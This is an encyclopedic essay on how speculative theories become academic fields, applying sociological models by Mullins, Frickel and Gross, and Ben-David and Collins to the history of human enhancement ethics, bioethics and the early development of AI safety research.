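# How speculative theory becomes an academic field: human enhancement ethics and AI safety

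## What an academic field is, and what makes a theory speculative

An academic field is a body of research with its own recognised questions, posts, publication venues, training and standards of good work. Most fields study something that already exists, such as rocks, languages or courts, but a few began as arguments about technologies that nobody had built. Human enhancement ethics asks whether healthy people should use technology to improve their bodies and minds, and much of its work has been about drugs, implants and genetic changes that did not yet exist. AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, began with essays about machines more intelligent than any person. Both now support working researchers, while other subjects with similar beginnings stalled.

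### Topics, communities, specialties, fields and disciplines

A topic is anything people can study, and no group owns it. Water is an example. The encyclopedia article *Discipline* (Hammarfelt, 2019) quotes the Dewey library classification's point that a book about water might belong under religion, commerce, chemistry or geology, among others.

A research community is a set of people who read and answer one another, whether or not they agree. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn (1962) describes one such community, the "electricians" of the early eighteenth century, in *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. They all experimented on electricity and most knew each other's work, but they disagreed about the basics. Some took attraction and friction as fundamental and treated repulsion as a side effect. Others considered attraction and repulsion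 equally fundamental, and a third group thought of electricity as a fluid that ran through conductors.

When the members of such a community become more closely connected, it becomes a specialty, a fairly small group whose members study the same topics, attend the same conferences, publish in the same journals and cite each other. Historians of economics are one example. In 1963 Derek de Solla Price estimated that a specialty has about 100 authors. In 2010 Brad Wray recalculated the figure as between 250 and 600, though Hammarfelt notes that it varies a great deal between disciplines.

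A field is broader than a specialty and need not match any university department. Bioethics, for example, includes people trained as philosophers, physicians, lawyers and theologians, some of whom work in hospitals or for governments.

A discipline is a field that also controls degrees. The sociologist Stephen Turner, whom Hammarfelt quotes, defines it as a subject in which degree-holders staff the departments that award the degrees, and those departments exchange students. The sociologist Jerry Jacobs also requires a discipline to be large. Physics clearly qualifies because most universities have a physics department, but fewer have one for astronomy, and Jacobs thinks its status is open to question. If even astronomy is a doubtful case, it is more useful to ask whether a young subject has become a field than whether it has become a discipline.

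### The marks of an established field

Kuhn named three institutional signs of an academic field, which were specialised journals, specialists' societies, and a claim to a special place in the curriculum. In the natural sciences, he thought, these usually appeared when a group accepted its first paradigm. By a paradigm he meant an achievement impressive enough to draw people away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them problems to solve. One example was Benjamin Franklin's theory of electricity. Once researchers studying electricity had accepted it, they no longer had to start every book from first principles, and they could build special equipment for narrow questions.

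Four more marks belong beside Kuhn's three: paid posts, doctoral training, shared methods and recognition by outsiders.

*Scholarly Communication in Education Journals* (2016) argues that journals uphold a community's shared values and certify what the community counts as knowledge. Johnson, in *The History of the History of Economics Society*, repeats more practical reasons why economists who studied political decision-making founded the journal *Public Choice*: existing journals considered such work outside their scope, and the papers that did appear were scattered. Between 1972 and 1977, other economists started journals for public, urban, environmental and comparative economics and for econometrics, each attached to a new society.

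Academic posts and doctoral training let a subject outlive its founders. In *What Are Academic Disciplines?*, Krishnan (2009) argues that a discipline can reproduce itself only through such institutions, and that a new discipline usually starts with a professorial chair at an established university. According to Becher and Parry (2005), a discipline must also keep up an active research frontier or face stagnation.

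Shared methods let one researcher check another's work, but they are also the mark of a discipline that respectable subjects most often lack. Krishnan lists six characteristics of a discipline (an object of research, specialist knowledge, theories, terminology, methods and an institutional form) but concedes that English literature, which universities still teach, has neither a unifying method nor a stable object. Krishnan also observes that subjects with "studies" in their names, most of them founded after the Second World War, are often weak in theory or method and lose some status as a result.

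Recognition by outsiders is harder to identify. It is evident when people with no stake in the subject treat the field's members as the people to ask, as a ministry might when it wants advice or a university might when it decides which departments to keep.

### Why the marks can arrive separately

Different people and institutions provide the features that make a subject an academic field. A few scholars and a willing publisher can start a journal. A donor can pay for a professorship, but only a university can award a doctorate. Shared methods depend on someone producing work that others want to copy, which money may encourage but cannot guarantee. Recognition from outside the field cannot come from its own members.

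The order therefore varies. *Interdisciplinary aspects of Knowledge Organization* quotes Immanuel Wallerstein on how the social sciences took shape between 1850 and 1945. In his account, universities created chairs first, then departments with courses leading to degrees, while scholars set up journals and associations. The economists of the 1970s already had posts but lacked somewhere to publish. Sociologists have proposed general models of the sequence, but none fits every case.

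Some subjects gain a few marks of an academic field but not the rest. *Smart Movements Start Academic Disciplines*, an essay from the effective altruism community (people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers), looks at research centres that donors on the American right have funded at universities, such as the Benson Center at the University of Colorado. These centres provide jobs, panels and conferences, but they offer few tenure-track positions, teach a small share of students and control no prestigious journals. This is fair evidence that a centre is weaker than a department, but much weaker evidence that starting with centres is a mistake, because these centres face political opposition that most new subjects do not.

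Kuhn allowed for exceptions. Medicine, technology and law exist mainly to meet a social need, so they could acquire journals and schools without first settling on a paradigm. He also remarked that the trappings of specialisation had lately "acquired a prestige of their own", so a group might now want a journal because having one looks serious. According to the historian Kurt Danziger, whom Hammarfelt cites, psychology became fragmented after psychologists brought personality, motivation and various applied subjects into the same institutions long before they could connect them intellectually.

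### What makes a theory speculative

In ordinary speech, a speculative claim is one with little evidence behind it. *Science & Speculation* (Currie 2021) describes several attempts by philosophers to make this idea more precise. Karl Popper praised "bold" hypotheses, which go against accepted knowledge and which many possible observations could refute. Peter Achinstein holds that a person speculates when they introduce a hypothesis as possibly true without knowing that there is evidence for it. Currie's earlier view was that people speculate when their interest in pursuing an idea exceeds the confidence the evidence warrants.

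Currie now thinks it is a mistake to define speculation by evidence, as all of these accounts do. Nearly every scientific result goes somewhat beyond its evidence, so such a definition makes almost everything speculative to some degree. It also leaves out the purpose of speculation. Currie instead calls a hypothesis speculative insofar as it is justified by its productivity, meaning that it may open a new line of inquiry, connect things already known, or lead to a better-supported hypothesis later. Evidence matters for only some of these purposes. In earlier work, Currie and Kim Sterelny called speculation idle if it cannot direct any further inquiry.

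Currie does not use this example, but the electricians' idea that electricity was a fluid was productive well before it was well supported. Those who held it could not account for many known cases of attraction and repulsion. But it led several of them to try to bottle the fluid, and in the 1740s their attempts produced the Leyden jar, a device for storing charge. Franklin's theory was later able to explain the jar, and this became the strongest argument for it.

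A speculative theory here means a systematic argument about things that cannot yet be observed, especially future technologies. I. J. Good's 1965 paper on the "ultraintelligent machine" is an example. Good defines such a machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argues, the machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The definition implies only that the machine could design a better one. The explosion also requires each round of improvement to make the next one possible at a useful rate, which nobody in 1965 could measure because there was no such machine to experiment on.

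So it may be decades before we know whether an argument like this is productive or idle. Alan Turing admitted in his paper on machine intelligence that he had no very convincing positive arguments, but he defended conjecture because it suggests lines of research and does no harm if writers keep it apart from proved fact. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, credit the speculation of Turing's and Good's generation with a profound influence on the people who later put these ideas into mathematical form. They work on the subject and are not neutral judges, but on Currie's account, that kind of influence is what we should look for. Haufe, in *Speculation*, a review of Achinstein's book of that name, points out that historians have repeatedly found a steady flow of speculation before major advances in science and mathematics. This is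 encouraging, but those historians mostly studied ideas that worked out, so their findings don't show how much speculation led nowhere.

### Peer review, hiring and grants without observations

Universities sort good work from bad mainly through three procedures, and a subject without observations has trouble with all of them.

A referee for an empirical journal asks whether the data support the claim. When a paper is about a technology that does not exist, the referee can check only whether the conclusion follows and whether the premises sound plausible, and competent people differ widely about plausibility. A field made up of such papers closely resembles optics before Newton as Kuhn described it. Writers on optics had no standard set of methods or phenomena that they all had to use and explain, and they addressed rival schools as much as nature. A referee in such a field may well belong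 to a rival school.

How hard it is to publish speculative theory depends on the host discipline, the established discipline that gives a new subject its posts, students and journals. Philosophers routinely publish thought experiments, so an ethicist can send a philosophy journal a paper about an imaginary pill and expect it to be taken seriously. A computer scientist with neither a theorem nor an experiment would find it much harder to get a paper into a computer science conference.

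Hiring committees look at training and publications. Hammarfelt notes that a committee may reject a candidate for a professorship solely for having the wrong disciplinary background. Historians expect a doctorate in history, while economists will also accept someone who publishes in economics journals. A person who has spent ten years studying a technology nobody has built may fail on either count, since no department trains people in the subject and few journals accept papers on it.

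Grant panels have a different difficulty because they must judge research before anyone has done it. The biologist Carl Bergstrom and the statistician Kevin Gross analysed the effect in 2021 and concluded that reviewing proposals discourages risky research, while reviewing finished work encourages it. New Things Under the Sun, a podcast about research on innovation, also discusses their conclusion. In *Risky Business*, an article from FQxI, an institute that funds foundational physics, Bergstrom says that researchers blame agencies for not funding risky work and agencies blame researchers for not proposing it. The problem is probably worse for speculative subjects than for risky research in general, because a risky experiment eventually yields a result that a referee can reward, whereas an argument about machines fifty years away may not yield one within a researcher's career.

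One response is to change the procedures. In *Existential Risk, Creativity and Well-Adapted Science*, Currie (2024) considers research on existential risk, meaning threats of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Because such events have no precedent and the uncertainty is great, Currie wants this research organised to favour creativity over steady output. But a funder who relaxes the usual tests will support more of both kinds of speculation that Currie distinguishes, productive and idle, and cannot easily tell them apart at the time.

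### Human enhancement ethics and AI safety

Human enhancement is the deliberate use of technology to improve the traits, abilities or wellbeing of healthy people, through drugs, brain devices, genetic changes, prosthetics and other means. Rueda (2023), in *The ethics of doing human enhancement ethics*, reports that publications on it have grown faster in recent decades than those on any other subject in bioethics and the philosophy of medicine. Some of the technologies exist, but hundreds of publications concern ones that do not. For example, Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson imagined a "God Machine" that, in 2050, monitors everyone's thoughts and intervenes only to prevent gravely immoral acts. They wanted to show that losing the freedom to do great harm need not be regrettable, not to forecast such a machine. Rueda calls this style speculative ethics, which means moral argument from "what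 if" scenarios without a claim to predict. He contrasts it with anticipatory ethics, which combines moral analysis with systematic foresight. Critics often use "speculative ethics" as an insult.

AI safety has historically centred on advanced systems and catastrophic risk, though its proper scope is disputed. Burden and colleagues write about the part they call AI existential safety, which aims to prevent AI from posing risks at least as morally significant as human extinction. Much of this work concerns alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what people intend. According to Burden and colleagues, thought about such risks was almost wholly speculative until about 2000, when researchers began to reason about AI systems using decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. Experimental work grew after 2014, once advances in machine learning had given researchers a better idea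 of what an advanced system might look like. AI safety researchers therefore now have something to observe, while writers on human enhancement who discuss a God Machine still do not.

### Two meanings of "the ethics of AI safety research"

The phrase can refer to moral argument about the risks from AI. Such argument is part of the subject from the start, because Burden and colleagues' definition measures risks by their moral significance, and someone has to explain what makes extinction bad and what would be equally bad. Alignment also raises the moral question of whether a system should follow the values of one person, an institution or humanity as a whole, which engineering cannot settle.

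The phrase can also refer to moral questions about doing the research, such as whether a public funder should pay for it when other problems are already hurting people, or whether researchers should publish a result that might help someone build a dangerous system. Rueda raises second-order questions like these about human enhancement, asking which methods suit the study of future technologies and what justifies funding it.

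Someone may believe that advanced AI threatens everyone alive and still think that a particular safety experiment is reckless. The growth of AI safety as a field involves both moral views about the risk and judgments about the research. Funding connects the two, because the case for paying safety researchers rests largely on moral arguments about risk. Anyone who doubts those arguments therefore has a reason to doubt the spending.

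## How intellectual movements become fields: the sociological models

Turing and Good wrote about highly intelligent machines decades before anyone could make a career of studying them. Such long gaps between an idea and a field are common, and often no field forms at all. Sociologists have tried to explain why only some ideas become fields by looking at scholars' careers, who works with whom, and what new subjects have in common with protest movements.

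### Psychology and the new professional role

Ben-David and Collins (1966), in *Social factors in the origins of a new science*, compared the history of experimental psychology in Germany, France, Britain and the United States to explain why the field grew when and where it did. They argued that the ideas existed in several countries, but growth began where scholars could take up a new professional role, a recognised job doing psychology and training others to do it.

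At Leipzig University, the ideas behind experimental psychology came well before the role of experimental psychologist. Ernst Heinrich Weber had pioneered the physiology of the senses there, and Gustav Fechner had developed ways to measure sensation. Robinson (2010) recounts in *Founding fathers* that both men had stopped lecturing long before Wilhelm Wundt arrived in 1875. By 1879 Wundt was running an Institute for Experimental Psychology.

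Wundt was a physiologist who had become a philosopher, and Ben-David and Collins thought this change of career was the most important factor. In what they called role hybridization, a scholar moves from one academic role to another and applies the methods of the old role to the questions of the new one. Physiology had higher scientific standing, but philosophy had more job openings. A physiologist who took a philosophy post therefore had a reason to study its questions experimentally, since this let him keep his standing as a scientist. Wundt's name for the subject, "physiological psychology", fits this account. According to Greenwood, of the City University of New York, he chose it because he wanted psychologists to adopt the experimental methods that had succeeded in physiology. He did not think that physiology could explain away the mind.

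A role lasts only if someone else can fill it, and Wundt trained many people. He oversaw 184 doctoral dissertations between 1875 and 1919, according to *An Academic Genealogy of Psychometric Society Presidents*. His students at Leipzig were also the participants in his experiments and had to learn to report their responses accurately, so doing research also trained researchers to some extent. Several students, such as the American James McKeen Cattell, came from abroad. Francis Galton also did significant work on psychology in Britain, but the subject was slower to gain its own institutions there.

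Wundt's laboratory did not, however, make psychology an independent discipline in German universities, where experimental psychologists were still struggling over their academic identity in 1914. Greenwood, by contrast, describes those universities as hospitable to new disciplines. The two views are compatible if we treat the marks of a field separately, since psychology gained a laboratory and doctoral students early but independence late. In the meantime, philosophy was its host discipline. A subject can evidently survive for decades on academic posts in another discipline, as human enhancement ethics has done within bioethics.

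The comparison also covers only four countries, and they are not independent cases, because Americans learned experimental psychology in Leipzig and took it home. The comparison makes it plausible that careers mattered, but it cannot show how much they mattered compared with, say, the wealth of the universities.

The US National Academies describe a different order of events. They say the founders of a discipline usually train in one of its parent disciplines. Once enough people have joined and are producing enough work, they set up societies, journals and departments. The founders may take the "often discomfiting step" of adopting a new professional identity only after that. Biochemistry, which grew out of partnerships between disciplines, is one of their examples. Ben-David and Collins, by contrast, argue that the chance of a new identity draws people in from the start. Both probably happen,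 since a scholar can want a new role long before any university offers one.

### Mullins's four stages

The sociologist Nicholas Mullins was more interested in what happens among researchers before such a role exists. In *The development of a scientific specialty*, Mullins (1972) based his model on the phage group, biologists and physicists who studied viruses that infect bacteria and helped to found molecular biology. In a 1973 book he applied the model to American sociology, asking why some theories become established and why all of them eventually die out.

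Mullins looked for four kinds of tie between researchers: communication (serious discussion of current research), co-authorship (reporting results jointly), apprenticeship (a teacher training and sponsoring a student), and colleagueship (two scientists working in the same laboratory). As a group develops, its members form more of these ties and fewer people work alone. Harvey (2012) describes the resulting stages in detail in *Social Research Glossary*, then criticizes them.

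| Stage | Communication | Joint work | Training | What can hold a group back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | People work on similar problems and may not know one another | Little coordinated effort | No groups of students | Nobody gathers round a shared piece of work |
| Network | Pairs and threes talk regularly, but the pairings change | Members start to work together and recruit one another | Some students join | No research breakthrough or agreed programme |
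| Cluster | Members talk intensively, mostly to people with similar interests, and the group has a name | Co-authorship becomes important | Graduate students gather round three or more people with doctorates, at one or a few institutions | The group still depends on personal ties |
| Specialty | Members know some of one another's work, but relations are less personal | Former students work at many institutions | Institutions regularly train people and recruit them into defined posts | New recruits stop coming |

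The word "normal" is confusing here because Mullins and Kuhn use it differently. Kuhn's "normal science" is the routine solving of puzzles under an accepted paradigm. Mullins's normal stage is closer to the time before a paradigm, when each researcher has several interests and commits to none of them for long.

The phage group shows how a field moved through the stages. Several physicists, among them Max Delbrück and Leo Szilard, decided in 1933–34 that the future of their part of physics lay in biology. Delbrück later emigrated to the United States and worked with Salvador Luria. For years phage researchers had little systematic contact. Delbrück and Luria were at different universities, the war cut off others, and most collaborations involved only two or three people. Erwin Schrödinger's 1944 book *What Is Life?* helped recruitment, but Delbrück realised that universities would not send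 him enough students soon enough to sustain the momentum of his and Luria's first discoveries.

His answer was a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, in New York State. By 1946 he, Luria and Alfred Hershey were recruiting systematically through it. Cold Spring Harbor also had continual seminars, money for postdoctoral researchers, and flexible short-term funds. The group agreed on what kind of research to do and how to present it. This shared programme and the yearly course gave the work continuity while the people kept changing. Even most of the earliest members did not stay, and more than forty per cent of the group were physicists who might have gone back to physics.

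Most groups never become specialties. Mullins thought the outcome depended mainly on whether researchers had a new theoretical orientation to guide them or were simply moving from one problem to the next. But a group also needed somewhere to train students, substantial problems to work on, money, a person willing to do the organising, and luck. Groups that do become specialties spread over many universities and lose the community spirit they had as clusters.

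For speculative subjects, the hard step is from network to cluster, where Mullins expected a research breakthrough. Delbrück and Luria could show prospective students their discoveries, but someone writing about a machine that nobody can build has only an argument and must hope that others find it as striking.

### Frickel and Gross's theory of movements

Researchers in Mullins's model mostly have to overcome distance and neglect, but new subjects also meet opposition. In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, Frickel and Gross (2005) define such a movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme against resistance from other scholars. These movements have a more or less coherent programme, need organisation, and last for a limited time. They are also political, because anyone who wants to change what a discipline studies is asking for a different distribution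 of jobs, money and attention. Concept Cartography's glossary entry *scientific/intellectual movement (sim)* gives as examples the movements that developed into gender studies, disability studies and indigenous studies.

Frickel and Gross offer four propositions about when movements emerge and succeed, each on the condition that other things are equal.

Frickel and Gross first propose that a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars have complaints about the main intellectual tendencies of the day. According to *R5* (2023), a set of reading notes on the article, they reason that breaking with the mainstream is risky, so a person needs a real grievance to do it, and eminent scholars are best placed to take the risk. One of their examples is Harold Garfinkel, who rejected the approach of Talcott Parsons, then dominant in American sociology, and founded ethnomethodology, the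 study of how people make sense of everyday life. But Garfinkel had trained under Parsons at Harvard, so he looks more like the other kind of leader they allow for, a younger scholar with good connections, than an eminent rebel.

Their next proposition is that movements do better when their members can get jobs, prestige, organisational support, money and chances to publish. Less eminent members matter because they do much of the routine research, run the conferences and edit the journals. A tight academic job market can help a movement at the start by making young scholars discontented, but the movement's members eventually need secure posts. Universities created many such posts in the 1970s, when they set up degree programmes in women's studies, African American studies and Chicano studies. Frickel has used this case to suggest that new fields may arrive in waves. Prestige may be scarcer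 than money. Frickel and Gross argue that only a few intellectual positions can hold scholars' attention at any one time, an idea they borrow from Collins, the co-author of the psychology study.

They also propose that success depends on access to places where members can have sustained contact with possible recruits. These are usually departments and laboratories with graduate programmes. Delbrück started the summer course at Cold Spring Harbor because such places were not supplying enough students, and the course served the same purpose. A movement without graduate programmes can therefore create a substitute, at least for a while.

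The last proposition, about framing, is that a movement's members have to present its ideas in ways that address the concerns of the scholars they want to win over. They have to appeal to how those scholars see themselves, for instance as rigorous scientists or as critics of society. They also have to define who belongs to the movement, distinguish it from its competitors, and tell a story about its origins. The common practice of dating experimental psychology from Wundt's laboratory in 1879 works as an origin story because it gives the subject a founder and a starting date, and makes Weber and Fechner forerunners.

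Intellectual movements resemble protest movements, but their risks and tactics differ. Scholars who join a movement in their discipline risk their reputations, whereas protesters may risk prison or death. Scholars who want to overturn an orthodoxy work largely by editing, teaching and organising conferences, so outsiders can find it hard to tell a movement from ordinary academic life.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview with Frickel

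At least one early AI safety organisation took an interest in this theory. In July 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the theory of safe advanced AI, published *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014), an interview in which Luke Muehlhauser summarised the definition and the four propositions. He then asked what follow-up work mattered most, who could use such research to solve practical problems, and what studies Frickel would like to see next.

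Frickel replied that if the theory was a recipe for changing the intellectual landscape, it was "still under development". Its most obvious users would be academics who wanted to redirect research in their own fields. He argued that ideas win when their supporters build networks and alliances to defeat rivals, and that the many scientists who believe the best new ideas drive science are largely mistaken. His example was the American dispute over climate change, in which scientists had good data and a theory to explain them, but those who denied the problem organised first and blocked policy.

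Frickel also acknowledged what sociologists did not know. Scholars had mostly added to the theory rather than challenged it. For example, Jerry Jacobs had applied it to enthusiasm for interdisciplinary research, and John Parker and Edward Hackett had added an account of the emotions that hold a group together. Parker has since written a book about theory groups, *Island Time* (2025). Frickel wanted comparisons across disciplines, countries and long periods, but he had not worked out how to identify movements systematically and asked readers for suggestions.

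The interview is good evidence that people in AI safety were studying how fields form while their own was still small, but weak evidence that they acted on what they learned. Neither man mentions AI, and an organisation can read about recruitment and framing without changing its own.

### Prediction and hindsight

For this kind of reader, the important question is whether anyone could have used the models in advance. It is easy to find a founder with a grievance, a sympathetic department and a summer school in the history of a successful subject. Failed subjects may have had all of these too, but historians write less about the failures.

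Harvey raises this objection against Mullins. Nobody identified the phage group as a group until it had become important, and its intellectual forebears are still debated, so a historian who draws its boundaries does so knowing how it turned out. Harvey also finds that Mullins distorted the history of Chicago sociology to fit his model. For instance, Mullins treated the death of the philosopher George Herbert Mead as a major reason why Chicago recruited few graduate students in the 1930s, without mentioning the economic depression or the retirement in 1934 of Robert Park, another leading figure. Harvey wrote a doctoral thesis on the Chicago school, and the criticism is strong on the facts of that case. It applies less to the phage group, because a group may well have had ties, students and a summer course before anybody named it.

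Calling the stages natural growth also overlooks deliberate effort. Delbrück and his allies planned their move into biology and then recruited for it, and one writer whom Harvey cites called their promotion of phage work a "plot". If people can deliberately push a group from one stage to the next, the stages describe what they have to accomplish, not what will happen by itself. The model is then less useful for forecasting but more useful to someone trying to build a field.

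Frickel and Gross included negative cases in their article and argued that researchers could measure the ties between a movement's members, the conditions they work in and the degree of success. Evidence could therefore in principle count against the theory, but part of it is close to being true by definition. The theory treats secure academic posts as a cause of success, yet having such posts is also part of what we mean by a movement's success. To avoid this circularity, a researcher would have to measure access to posts at one date and the movement's standing at a much later one. The proposition about complaints has a different weakness. Eminent scholars nearly always have complaints, so we cannot tell whether complaints make movements more likely unless someone also counts the ones that did not lead to a movement.

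The remedy is to begin with many subjects, including unsuccessful ones, and follow them forward. A project at Linköping University, *the origins of new disciplines in biology*, traces 22 research areas over nearly two centuries. Other researchers use large collections of publications, the kind of data Frickel thought might help. *Early Detection of Research Trends* (2019) compares its method for predicting new research topics with older theories, including one in which communities of researchers exchange tools and theories until a new area appears. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (2021) also cites Frickel and Gross. But publication data is less useful for predicting speculative subjects, because their first arguments may circulate for years in essays and private discussion before there are enough papers to count.

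For now, the models are more useful for identifying what a struggling group lacks than for predicting which groups will succeed. Mullins's model gives us good reason to expect that a subject with brilliant founders but no students will be in trouble when the founders retire. It doesn't predict whether someone will recruit students before then, for example by starting a summer school.

### Whether it matters that an idea is right

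A scientist might object that these models leave out the main reason a theory succeeds, which is that it works, as Franklin's theory of electricity did.

Frickel and Gross set such reasons aside on principle. They follow an approach in the sociology of science that attributes the acceptance of an idea to social processes, not to its truth. This is a sensible working rule, because it stops a historian from saying that a theory won because it was right and then looking no further, but it would be much harder to defend as a description of science. Frickel himself took a milder position in the interview, calling new ideas necessary but insufficient. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), a blog essay on the theory, sensibly observes that science involves both rationally directed thought and social influence.

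Ben-David and Collins's comparison leaves open whether the quality of ideas affects a field's growth. If the same ideas were available in several countries, those ideas cannot explain why growth began in one of them, but worse ideas might still have grown less well in Leipzig.

Mullins gives ideas a larger role. Harvey complains that in Mullins's model the content of the science matters only because it holds the group together. Mullins does say little about how theories change, but he also holds that a network goes no further without a research breakthrough, and that scientists are justified in adopting a new viewpoint only if it solves problems and points to new ones. Such success depends partly on what the world is like. Students would not have kept coming to Cold Spring Harbor if phage experiments had produced nothing.

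The three sociological models also have no obvious place for new tools, which can make a whole set of questions answerable regardless of researchers' friendships. Creager (2009), in *Phosphorus-32 in the Phage Group*, notes that historians who follow technologies, instruments and materials see different turning points in molecular biology from those who follow ideas and institutions. Radioisotopes, for example, became essential tools in the life sciences after the Second World War.

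A useful theory can also help a field grow, even if the theory isn't true. If it gives a doctoral student a manageable problem, or an official an answer to a question, it attracts people and money. This is also compatible with Frickel and Gross's propositions, which is one reason it is so hard to separate an idea's merits from its supporters' skill.

The Linköping project starts from the observation that there are always more good ideas than resources, so scientists, universities and funders have to judge which ideas are most promising. It adds that social influence is known to affect decisions whose outcomes are uncertain. The outcomes of research on technologies that do not exist are especially uncertain, so we should expect reputation, recruitment and framing to matter more in a speculative field than they did among the phage researchers, who could run experiments. Whether a speculative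 field grows is therefore weaker evidence of whether its claims are right.

### Stages and factors

The stages here follow Mullins, and each factor from the three models appears at the stage where it seems to matter most. The order is typical but can vary, and framing matters throughout.

1. Scattered authors work on similar questions. They come together when people with some standing share a complaint about existing research and have a result or argument to gather round.
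2. A network forms as they discuss current work and recruit one another. To go further it needs a research programme, an early success, an organiser, and places where newcomers can meet members.
3. A cluster has a name and trains students at one or a few institutions. It outlasts its founders only if there are money, places to publish, and paid roles for those students, either in a host discipline or outside it.
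4. An established field has members at many institutions and regular ways to train and hire their successors. It declines if recruits stop coming.

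## Human enhancement ethics: growth inside bioethics

Human enhancement ethics developed within bioethics, the study of moral problems in medicine and the life sciences. Bioethicists had only recently gained posts, students and journals of their own, helped by a scandal and an act of Congress.

### Scandal, law and the demand for ethicists

The first bioethics institutions were founded before the law that made bioethics useful to governments. In 1969 the philosopher Daniel Callahan and the psychiatrist Willard Gaylin founded the institute in New York State that became the Hastings Center. In 1971 Georgetown University, in Washington, opened the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, and Callahan started the *Hastings Center Report*. *Half a century of bioethics and philosophy of medicine* (Bystranowski, Dranseika and Żuradzki, 2022) calls the *Report* the first bioethics journal.

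The Nuremberg Code of 1947, a response to the experiments of Nazi doctors, gave doctors written rules on human experiments, but American legislators acted only after a scandal at home. In July 1972 the journalist Jean Heller reported that the US Public Health Service had for decades observed Black men with syphilis at Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them. Congressional hearings exposed other abuses, and in July 1974 President Nixon signed the National Research Act, which had passed the Senate by 72 to 14 and the House by 311 to 10 (Mark Rothstein and Leslie Wolf, *National Research Act at 50*, Hastings Center, 2024).

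The Act created a national commission to work out the ethics of research on people. It also required institutions that wanted federal money for such research to have a review board, a local committee that examines each study before it starts. The Act applied only to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, and the other agencies had no common set of rules until 1991. Alexander Capron, who directed a later presidential commission on medical ethics, points this out in a comment on an essay by Rothstein and Wolf, who write that the requirement covered all federally funded research.

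Congress told the commission's eleven members to identify the basic ethical principles of research, a question philosophers were well placed to answer. The members consulted Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, both then at the Kennedy Institute, and reduced an initial seven principles to three: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and limiting harm) and justice. These became the core of the Belmont Report, which the commission finished in 1978. A committee of doctors and administrators could use the report, though critics complain that it neither ranks the principles nor explains what to do when they conflict. Beauchamp and Childress developed the approach in a textbook that has gone through eight editions. Congress's request for principles had given bioethics something close to a shared method.

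The law also created a large demand for ethical expertise. The United States had about 2,300 review boards in 2023, and each needs at least five members, so Rothstein and Wolf put the minimum total membership at 11,500. But none of these members has to be an ethicist, and the work is often unpaid, so most ethicists' salaries probably came from elsewhere. In *A history of transhumanist thought* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists other sources of demand that a cynic might point to: medical schools that had to train students to behave, hospital boards that wanted to advertise their standards, journalists who wanted sound bites, and politicians who wanted to refer controversies to a committee. His kinder explanation is that modern medicine raised difficult moral problems and decent people wanted someone to think about them systematically. On either explanation, bioethics grew because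 people outside the field had a use for it, even though Bostrom considered its methods unclear and much of its scholarship poor.

### The transhumanists' own discipline

Bostrom was also trying to start a discipline. Transhumanists believe people should be free to use technology to change themselves radically. Bostrom's history of how they organised is a participant's account. In the 1970s and 1980s, enthusiasts for life extension, space colonies and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) mostly kept to separate groups. Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. The institute's conferences, and above all its email list, brought these people together into what Mullins would have called a network.

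In February 1998 Bostrom, then in the philosophy department of the London School of Economics, announced the World Transhumanist Association, which he had founded with David Pearce. Bostrom's *Announcement* (1998) gives its aim as "turning transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline". He asked for volunteers to design a logo and said the association would hold conferences and publish a *Journal of Transhumanism*.

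The association's membership grew quickly, to about 3,000 people in more than 100 countries by 2005, though volunteers still did all the work. It had an annual conference and a journal, by then renamed the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, but it could not award degrees or offer anyone an academic career.

Bostrom published his history of the movement in that journal. It begins by claiming that the desire for new capacities is as old as our species, which is the kind of origin story that Frickel and Gross expect from an intellectual movement. Scholars later disputed parts of the story. Porter (2017), in *Bioethics and Transhumanism*, summarises an article by Susan Levin, who argues that transhumanists misread Plato, Aristotle and the myth of Prometheus. Levin says the ancients believed people could approach an ideal but never reach it, whereas transhumanists expect to become the superior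 beings they describe.

Levin's article appeared in a special issue of the *Journal of Medicine and Philosophy*, one of the main bioethics journals. Nearly twenty years after Bostrom's announcement, Porter described transhumanism as a movement that had long been small or even fringe but was gaining influence. Bioethicists were studying it, though it had not become a discipline.

### Bioethicists take up enhancement

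Bioethicists had reached the same subject by another route, through practical questions about what doctors should do. Suppose a doctor prescribes growth hormone to a child whose body does not make enough of it. Most people would call this treatment. If the doctor gives the same drug to a short child with normal hormone levels, it looks more like enhancement. Insurers wanted to know whether they had to pay for such things, and doctors whether they had to provide them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) cites work on this boundary from 1989 onwards and treats a 1998 publication by Erik Parens, of the Hastings Center, as foundational. Jonathan Glover had discussed the use of genetics to change people as early as 1984, in *What Sort of People Should There Be?*

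The boundary between treatment and enhancement proved hard to draw. One proposal, discussed in the encyclopedia entry, is that treatment restores the functioning normal for a person's species, age and sex, and anything beyond that is enhancement. But a vaccine can raise a healthy person's resistance to disease above the normal range, and nearly everyone regards vaccination as proper medicine. Another proposal is that treatment must address a diagnosable disease. The disagreement helped the literature grow, because each proposal gave other philosophers something to criticise.

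The US government gave the subject official standing in 2003, when the President's Council on Bioethics, which George W. Bush had set up under Leon Kass, published *Beyond Therapy*. The report considered using biotechnology to produce better children, superior performance, longer lives and happier moods, and was mostly wary of all four. The council followed a line of federal advisory bodies that began with the commission of 1974, so enhancement ethics benefited from a model that Congress had devised for a quite different problem. The council's wariness probably did the subject no harm, because anyone who favoured enhancement now had a prominent report to answer.

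Supporters of enhancement found secure posts at Oxford. Julian Savulescu became the university's Uehiro Professor of Practical Ethics in 2002 and directed a centre funded by a Japanese foundation. Bostrom became director of the new Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. Both worked within the philosophy faculty, and they edited a collection of essays for Oxford University Press.

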